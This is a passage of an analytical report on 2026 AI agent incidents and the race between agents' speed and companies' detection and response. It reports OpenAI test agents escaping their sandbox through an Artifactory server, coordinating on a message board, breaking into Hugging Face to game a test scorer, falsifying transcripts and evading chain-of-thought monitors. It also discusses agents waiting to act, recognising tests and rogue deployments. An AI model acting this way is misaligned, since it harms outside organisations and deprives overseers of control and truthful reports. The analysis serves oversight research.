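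A second request can cancel some outside effects, but it rarely restores the original situation exactly. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server. Restoring the agent's files doesn't shut down the server, so the software must also tell the cloud provider to do that. The provider will still charge for the time used. Cancelling a flight may also incur a fee, and someone else may have taken the seat by the time the agent tries to book it again.

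An action can also be harder to undo once other people or programs have acted on its results. If an agent lowers a price by mistake and 200 customers order at that price, correcting it doesn't settle what the company owes them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a similar problem when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's work may require changing the work of the others.

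Restoring only the company's side can create new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at 10:05 and the company restores its systems to their state at 10:00. The agent then has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicated actions after a restart among the known failures. PocketOS had a related problem while running on the three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, which processed their payments, was still billing them.

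Some designs therefore delay an agent's outside effects until the task has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a temporary copy of the files, and its messages and outside requests wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the software checks all the steps together and either releases everything or discards it. In one example, an agent reads server logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks harmless on its own, but the software can trace the message back to the file with the key.

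Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that led to a policy violation when the agent ran without protection. Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers adapted those defences themselves, so the comparison needs an independent repeat. In a separate test of five rollback sequences, restoring the local state took a median of about four milliseconds. However, Cordon cannot take back a message after releasing it from the outbox, though it can keep a record to help with compensation.

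## Detection delays in the AI agent incidents of 2026

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in. People had several chances to stop a slower incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and stayed for more than two days. OpenAI's staff had noticed the first signs of trouble over six weeks earlier.

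Most of the evidence on timing comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside view of what the agents did. They worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with Greenblatt on contract from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed over a thousand transcripts, largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so OpenAI is the main source for when its staff noticed what the agents were doing.

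### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. It could fetch software packages only through an internal OpenAI server running Artifactory, a program made by JFrog.

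ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They left each other messages on Artifactory and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

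The agents broke into another company's systems to pass a test. OpenAI believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

### Five signals in 54 days

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did | Time from the first leak at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July | 46 days before |
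| 27 June | Something was scanning the internal network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by AI agents | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | 5–6 days after |
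| 19 July | Internal accounts were behaving unusually | Began stopping the test runs the same day | 8 days after |

Agents first used Artifactory to reach outside machines at 18:24 UTC on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw both the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The responders who handled the alert on 27 June also found the board. Yet OpenAI writes that when it repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, about 40 days after the internal team saw the board, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its significance.

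The alert on 27 June came within 28 hours of agents taking administrator control of Artifactory, so the detection time D for that step was short. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and the agents kept control for another eight days. They lost it only because their heavy use made the server unavailable late on 4 July, which led responders to look at the server again.

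OpenAI then removed a shared password, blocked the routes the agents had used and restricted what they could request. The rebuilt server went online at 01:16 on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through it again at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours later. The next day they exploited a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

An alert at 12:03 on 19 July started OpenAI's response, eleven and a half days after the agents had got out again. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. By then, the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for almost six days.

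OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.

### Fifty-eight hours at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the report as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). For the first two days, the agents were mostly preparing on other companies' machines, where Hugging Face could not see them. Hugging Face had its first chance to respond on 11 July, when one of its servers first disclosed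 internal data.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server disclosed its settings, including credentials | 0 |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents posted working credentials on their message board | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours 5 minutes |
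| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents downloaded private source code | 44 hours 12 minutes |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | 57 hours 36 minutes |

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account, puts the use of that credential at 22:43, while OpenAI puts it at around midnight. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker (a program that processes datasets) to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages as one system) in under 13 hours.

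The last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, the detection delay D, measured from the first leak, was between about 43 and 58 hours, and the response took at most 14 hours.

This was too slow to meet D + R < T and keep the source code private, because the agents had the code after 44 hours. But a person could have met that deadline. An analyst who saw the first leak ten hours late would still have had more than an hour before the agents ran their first command, and about eight hours before they gained administrator access to several clusters.

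The attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that alerting was previously slower at weekends.

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their severity as it should have, and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face, however, said in its first announcement that an AI system that combines signals caught the intrusion. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late.

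The number of actions made the intrusion harder to investigate. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a replay page that accompanies the written timeline, counts 17,613 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. A person spending ten minutes on each would need nearly 1,300 hours to review that day's actions. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents let an attacker test more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret.

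Some of that evidence was also unreadable at first. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Hugging Face found the rest in the same logs after working out the key.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. It now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

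In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts. OpenAI says that no tampering attempt it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Whatever the exact extent of the falsification, it does not explain the long delays, because OpenAI's staff had genuine signals available in May, June and July.

### What the two companies could reverse

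Both companies could repair their own systems. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or published software. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It also began rebuilding the affected cluster and its database.

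Neither company could make the copied material secret again. The agents had accessed five datasets that appeared to contain material from cybersecurity tests, including a 731-megabyte private file, and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI can delete the copies on its own machines, but some of the material had also passed through public storage.

SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories the agents used to store their tools and results. A threat-intelligence team's automatic monitoring catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them, including largely intact stolen files. The uploads the team recorded spanned less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July. Other people could have collected the same files in that time.

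Stolen credentials are easier to deal with if somebody knows about the theft. On 13 July, agents took the key that OpenAI's Artifactory server used to sign access tokens. OpenAI did not yet know about the theft and had not replaced the key. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key among leftover files and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the key quickly could have made the theft harmless, but the delay allowed a second break-in.

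### A failure to act as well as to detect

None of OpenAI's monitors led staff to discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. The company already had software that checked a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. But it used this software mainly to monitor its internal use of coding agents, and much less to monitor research tests like ExploitGym.

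People saw the earlier signals, but work carried on. The clearest case was on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the right test and found agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. By then the detection delay D had ended, but the response time R continued because nobody decided to stop the agents.

The staff on call have a reasonable defence. ExploitGym tests agents' ability to attack software, so a network scan during the test may look like expected behaviour. If a company stopped every run that raised a suspicious alert, it might never complete a test. No one knew about the flaw that agents would exploit on 9 July, so engineers could not have patched it on 27 June.

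That defence is weaker for 5 July. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server, created accounts for themselves and installed programs on it. It fixed the flaws they had used and restarted the tests two days later. This would be a normal way to handle a software fault, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to look for another way out. OpenAI would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if it had kept the tests off until someone understood why the agents had attacked the server, since the agents involved came from tests launched after the restart. OpenAI says, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

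The delay also affected the internal research model that later led the attack, because OpenAI was still training it. During part of that training, agents had access to the message board and, through Artifactory, to the internet. They were sometimes rewarded for answers they got by probing the systems around them, which made probing more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that probing had become more common as training went on, and that agents had begun sharing more serious information with each other.

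The rate of harm in the formula loss = rate of harm × (D + R) was therefore rising while nobody acted. Stopping the training in late May, when the internal team first saw the forbidden access, might have produced a model less inclined to try the same thing in July. OpenAI's data cover only part of the training and do not prove this, but they are a good reason to treat a small violation during training as urgent even if it does no immediate damage.

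### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

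The events of 19 July show how much these limits could save. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. If both limits had applied and each had taken its full 30 minutes, the pause would have come by 13:03. Several things happened after that time:

- At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.
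- At 15:59, they took control of the machine underneath their sandbox.
- At 16:48, they created an administrator account, which responders did not delete until 00:55 the next day.
- At 17:34, they completed one of the test's challenges, three minutes before the first runs were due to end.

The rule also means that staff who are unsure would now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The alert that day was real, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. A reviewer could still get around the rule by labeling an attack a false alarm if the test seemed to invite it.

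The limits don't shorten the time before a monitor detects anything. About 276 of the 281.5 hours between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the first stopped runs on 19 July passed before the alert. Even if OpenAI had then met both targets, the total delay would have been less than 2% shorter.

The benefit depends mostly on whether the new monitors detect trouble sooner. OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight. The claim is also fairly modest, because the agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before the first leak, so a page two days after their escape would still have satisfied it.

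There is some reason to think that a monitor reading what the models wrote would have had plenty of evidence to find, at least with models that write down what they intend. According to OpenAI, the models were very explicit in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the test's scorer. Wijk and colleagues quote agents that wrote with obvious excitement about discovering the message board.

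However, OpenAI built up this monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, and says that hindsight improved its ability to find similar behaviour in old records. A system tuned on a known attack will usually perform better on that attack than on the next one. The claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. If the monitor would have paged staff a hundred other times that week, they might have treated the important page as they treated the alert on 27 June. A fairer test would run the monitor on incidents its developers had never seen and count the false alarms.

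### Other incidents and the test in September

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, left their tests. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest cases dated from April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

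In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes a newer case, in which an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot.

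| Incident | Act | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents' first forbidden internet access through Artifactory | 26 May | About 26 May | August |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of Artifactory | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; takeover recognised on 5 July | August |
| OpenAI agents' probing of government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
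| Hugging Face intrusion, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | Probably 13 July | 16 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion, as seen by OpenAI | Internet access from 8 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI agent's query to an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

A date marked "by" in the detection column is the latest possible detection date, because a company has to know about an incident before it can announce it. In Anthropic's earliest cases, at least three months passed between the act and its disclosure, but staff may have known for part of that time. The delay still harms outsiders, because an organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot replace its passwords or check what the intruder copied.

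The incident of 20 September is the first chance to see whether OpenAI's new targets made a difference. OpenAI reported it within five days, so the detection delay D was at most five days, apparently an improvement on the eleven and a half days for the agents' escape in July. But a five-day limit is far too loose to test a 30-minute target, because the alert could have come within minutes or on the fourth day.

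There is better evidence that OpenAI has become more willing to act. In June, its staff let a run continue after tracing an alert to it. In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Press Trust of India links the pause to the chatbot query, while the Associated Press links it to the government websites. Either way, the company accepted a major disruption to its work before anyone had shown serious damage. It was under heavy public scrutiny by then, which may have influenced the decision as much as the new rules did.

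The agent still escaped, so the controls OpenAI had tightened after July failed in this case. To judge the targets themselves, outsiders would need to know when the agent first got past the filter, when a staff member received the alert, and when the run stopped.

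## The argument that a self-improving agent would outrun any audit

A 30-minute limit for alerting staff may suit the agents of 2026 and be far too slow for their successors. Some people argue that once AI agents can improve themselves, no audit will be fast enough to stop them. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Agents grow faster and more skilled, partly because they help to build better versions of themselves.
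2. Detection and response involve people and procedures, which set a minimum for D + R.
3. Some harmful actions within an agent's reach are irreversible.
4. No sign that staff would recognise as dangerous comes early enough for them to act on it.
5. So at some point D + R exceeds T, and the audit can only describe the damage.

Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, says in Cybernews' *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that once a system is really intelligent, it will "run circles around whatever guardrails you have in place".

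The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same agent at the same time. For some harms, the conclusion is already true without self-improvement, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Self-improvement matters for harms that now take hours or days but, according to the argument, will eventually take minutes.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea of runaway improvement comes from a 1965 essay by the statistician I. J. Good (*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, dates it to 1964). Good imagined a machine better than any person at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Lermen (2026) lists later work that developed the idea, including a 2013 paper by the AI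 safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each makes a lot more possible, a system could far surpass human ability before people had organised a response.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this argument to monitoring in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He discussed the *tripwire*, a tamper-responding safeguard that tests a system for signs of danger and shuts it down if it finds any. He thought tripwires were useful while developers were building a system, but doubted that they could contain a superintelligent one, which might find a way around any test people devised. The main reason to think that no early sign would appear is what he called a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and acts against its makers only once it is strong enough to succeed.

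Others expected growth to be gradual. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought progress would come from many small innovations spread across many firms, so no single system would leap ahead of the rest. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If they are right, auditors will benefit because weaker agents will try harmful things and fail before stronger ones succeed, and because defenders will have AI systems about as good as the attacker's. But gradual growth could still be fast, and an economy that doubles in a year would leave very little time to rewrite a security procedure.

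The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have warned that AI systems able to copy and improve themselves could threaten humanity's existence within our lifetimes, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

### A model of the shrinking margin

Suppose T halves every h months while D + R stays fixed. The margin is gone after

h × log2(T/(D + R)) months,

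where the logarithm counts how many times T can halve before it equals D + R.

The agents at Hugging Face needed roughly 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several clusters, which gives an estimate for T. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits add up to one hour for D + R. T would have to halve about 3.7 times to fall to one hour. If each halving takes four months, the margin lasts about 15 months.

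| D + R | h = 2 months | h = 4 months | h = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 months | 15 months | 44 months |
| 30 minutes | 9 months | 19 months | 56 months |
| 1 minute | 19 months | 38 months | 115 months |

Each halving of D + R preserves the margin for exactly h more months, however hard the halving is to achieve. When h is four months, a company that wanted to keep its margin for another five years would have to halve D + R fifteen times, from one hour to about a tenth of a second.

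Nobody has measured h, so its value is an assumption. METR and others publish doubling times of a few months for AI models, but these describe the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model that can now do a two-day job instead of a one-day job does not necessarily do either faster. It may instead become able to do new kinds of harm, such as finding and deleting a second set of backups. T would then fall suddenly, for example by staying at a day for a year and dropping to ten minutes when a new model arrived.

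T can also have a minimum. The model transfer in the earlier example takes 67 minutes no matter who starts it, unless the sender finds a faster line or a way to make the file smaller. A bank's waiting period stays the same however capable a customer's agent becomes. For such harms, a company with a D + R of one hour keeps its margin indefinitely, provided the agent can't get around the delay.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

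In 2026, self-improvement mostly meant people at AI companies using the current model to help build the next one. An agent's maker replaces it with a better model every few months, and the agent doesn't grow more capable within hours. An auditor could therefore, in principle, test the audit against each new model before anyone uses that model for real work. This process is much slower than the intelligence explosion Good described, but it seems to be speeding up.

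Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads. In a piece titled *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist reports that the share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, and Claude could lead a large share of it without speeding it up much if it leads only the easy parts.

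Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots in an orchard that pick only the low-hanging fruit. A METR experiment had results consistent with this comparison. According to The Decoder, METR gave six models a program that trains a small language model. Volunteers had already made the program 33 times faster, and each model could spend up to $10,000 speeding it up further. The models made only small contributions. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human work costs about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, so people might have gained about 4% with the same budget.

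That test started from a record set in March, and the evidence since then points to faster progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version of its report, where it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

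METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's benchmark scores had climbed an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not.

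There are good reasons to treat 1.9 as a rough number:

- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
- Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look bigger, as Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report.
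- Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster.

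METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that software or a language model can grade, and AI performance on messier work may be improving more slowly. That should reassure auditors less than economists, because breaking into a server is an unusually well-specified task. It is easy to check whether a password works.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all their work, progress should have sped up far more than twofold. Both figures could be right if AI makes slightly more than half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The staff may also have overestimated their gains.

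The argument requires each improvement to lead to another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop depends on its *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows how much of an improvement comes back as further improvement. In a simplified version with one loop, if the product is 0.5, a 10% gain in capability leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains die out after adding up to roughly 20%. If the product is 1.2, a 10% gain leads to another 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains keep growing.

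The economists' rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much a better model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They listed factors that could slow progress, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds a loop in which higher output funds more research.

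An acceleration would change the shrinking-margin model less than one might expect. Suppose T starts by halving every four months, and the pace of halving itself doubles every year. After t months, T has halved

(12/(4 ln 2)) × (2^(t/12) − 1)

times. This reaches 3.7 after about 11 months, compared with 15 at a constant pace. Cutting D + R to 30 minutes then buys two months instead of four. The starting margin is so small that it disappears before the acceleration has had much time to build up.

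The latest news gives some support to people who expect a fast acceleration. In November 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one test, the model cut the training time of a small language model by an average of 43%, therandomarchivist reports. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a higher level, "Critical", for capabilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, but OpenAI did not give the model that rating for self-improvement.

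Forecasts have moved as well. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In October he moved his most likely year to 2027, according to therandomarchivist, and in November all six forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. These forecasts are informed guesses, and some come from people whose companies are trying to build what they predict.

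### Whether defenders can speed up too

Nothing in the argument so far prevents defenders from using the same AI. If an agent becomes twice as fast, so might the program that reads its logs, and only the ratio of T to D + R matters. Suppose T halves every h months and D + R halves every g months. When g is longer than h, the margin lasts

log2(T/(D + R)) / (1/h − 1/g) months.

Suppose T is 13 hours, D + R is one hour and h is four months. Defenders who halve their delay every year then keep their margin for 22 months, and those who halve it every six months keep their margin for 44 months. Defenders who halve their delay every four months, matching the agent's pace, never lose their margin.

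Human review limits how far D + R can fall. If someone has to spend ten minutes confirming each alert, D + R can't go below ten minutes, even if everything else in the process becomes instantaneous. T falls to ten minutes after 25 months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all of the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code.

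A company under that kind of pressure may keep its reviewers but leave them too little time to review properly. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy quoted by Cybernews, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check agents' work in time. He thinks a better measure of oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. That time is D plus the part of R spent judging the alert, and companies could publish it.

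But the ten-minute minimum is a policy, and a company can change it by letting software stop an agent without human approval, as the next section discusses. This weakens the premise that people set the minimum. Companies keep a person in the process because automatic stops have drawbacks, but they can choose to accept those drawbacks for the most dangerous permissions.

A more difficult objection is that better agents also become harder to detect. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. If a stronger agent halves the chance that each check catches it, the average wait for a successful check roughly doubles, even if each check is instantaneous, so defenders who measure only their software's speed would miss the delay.

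### Restoring an earlier version of the model

An AI model is a set of files, and its maker keeps copies of earlier versions. If an agent's behaviour gets worse after an update, the company can stop the agent and load an earlier version. This completely reverses the change in the model, which is usually impossible with changes in an employee.

As with any backup, the company has to know which version is sound, and restoring it does nothing about passwords the agent has already stolen or messages it has sent.

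Copies outside the company are the biggest problem, because they keep running even if the company shuts down its own copy. OpenAI's framework prioritizes capabilities, including self-improvement, whose risks meet several criteria, one of which is being "instantaneous or irremediable". Under the condition D + R < T, such harms either leave almost no time to respond or leave nothing to restore afterwards.

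However, getting a copy of the model out takes time, and a large upload to an unknown address is one of the easier things to watch for. Running the stolen copy then requires expensive computers, and training a better successor requires many more. A company that can't monitor everything an agent does would gain a lot from monitoring the few connections through which its model's files could leave.

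### Whether self-improvement leaves traces

Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, which adds to the electricity bill. Testing new ideas takes computing power too. An agent that tried to improve itself in secret would therefore have to leave signs in usage records and bills long before it became dangerous, and an auditor could notice that a thousand chips were unaccounted for without reading the agent's reasoning.

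Forethought, a research organisation, disputes the assumption that hardware would limit how fast AI could improve itself. It describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems find better training methods, model designs and supporting programs for existing chips. This could happen quickly because it wouldn't require building new factories. The process would still use those chips, however, and that use would still appear in the records.

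People might not notice an agent's extra usage. A chart that Willison reproduced shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. An agent that secretly doubled its own usage in August would have produced a smaller rise than the legitimate one. In a company running 30,000 agents, 30 extra ones would increase the total by 0.1%.

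METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Self-improvement would be easiest to hide at an AI company, because its computers are meant for training and testing models.

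People may also see the evidence but disagree about whether it is a warning sign, and in that case it does not shorten D. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold, though both organisations had seen a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the later assessment that the threshold had been crossed.

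### Whether an agent would wait

The July attack on Hugging Face came after weeks of visible misbehaviour, but a strategic agent could avoid giving that warning by waiting. It would do nothing suspicious while T was longer than D + R, and would begin once it could finish the whole job before anyone responded. All its preparatory steps would then happen in the last few minutes.

An auditor can learn little from a clean record about whether an agent is waiting to misbehave. Suppose the auditor initially believes there is an 80% chance that the agent is harmless, a 10% chance that it will misbehave as soon as it can, and a 10% chance that it will wait. A year without incidents rules out the second possibility. The chance that the agent is harmless rises to 89%, but the chance that it is waiting also rises, to 11%.

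Staging a false opportunity to see whether the agent takes it would help if the agent couldn't tell it was a test. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the previous version. An agent can recognise tests without having a plan, but the skill would be useful to one that did.

Waiting is difficult, however. The agent has to know how long detection and response take, which it may be able to learn only by setting off an alarm. It also has to act before its maker replaces it with a model that may have a different goal, and it can't know when that will happen. Finally, every copy has to avoid revealing the plan. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of revealing it. Over 15 months, the chance that at least one does is about 78%.

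That calculation treats the copies as independent, but they are the same model. If one copy reliably keeps quiet in a given situation, the others probably will too, so the true chance could be much lower. The slip also has to reach someone who understands it, and that did not happen at OpenAI in May and June.

The agents of 2026 scanned networks, created accounts and left tens of thousands of messages where staff could find them. This is mild evidence that models of that generation were not waiting for a better moment, but it comes only from agents that acted, since an agent that had decided to wait would not appear in any incident report.

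## Preventing, delaying or automatically stopping the action

If a company prevents an agent from performing the harmful action, the agent gains nothing by waiting until D + R exceeds T. The company can also delay the action's effect, which lengthens T, or have software stop the agent, which removes human delay from D + R. Security engineers, market regulators and designers of distributed systems developed most of these remedies for other purposes.

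### Permissions the agent does not have

The simplest way to prevent an action is to withhold the permission it requires. If the agent's account can't delete backups, T for that deletion is infinite, however fast the agent is. But it is hard to know what the agent can really do, because it may find a password someone left in a file or exploit a fault in the software that checks permissions.

The founder of PocketOS did not know that his token for web domains could also delete volumes. OpenAI describes two similar surprises. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Two weeks earlier, another agent had started with an ordinary password that many agents shared for downloading packages. It used the password to get a genuine renewal token, which it sent to the server with a forged administrator token. The forgery's signature was invalid, but the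 server replied with a valid administrator token.

Write-once storage prevents everyone from deleting a file for a fixed period. Amazon's storage service has a mode in which even the account's owner can't delete or overwrite a protected file before that period ends. This is at least as useful for backups as for the logs covered in an earlier section. It doesn't stop an agent from copying the files, though, and if the company encrypts them, deleting the encryption key has the same effect as deleting the data.

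### Approval before a destructive command

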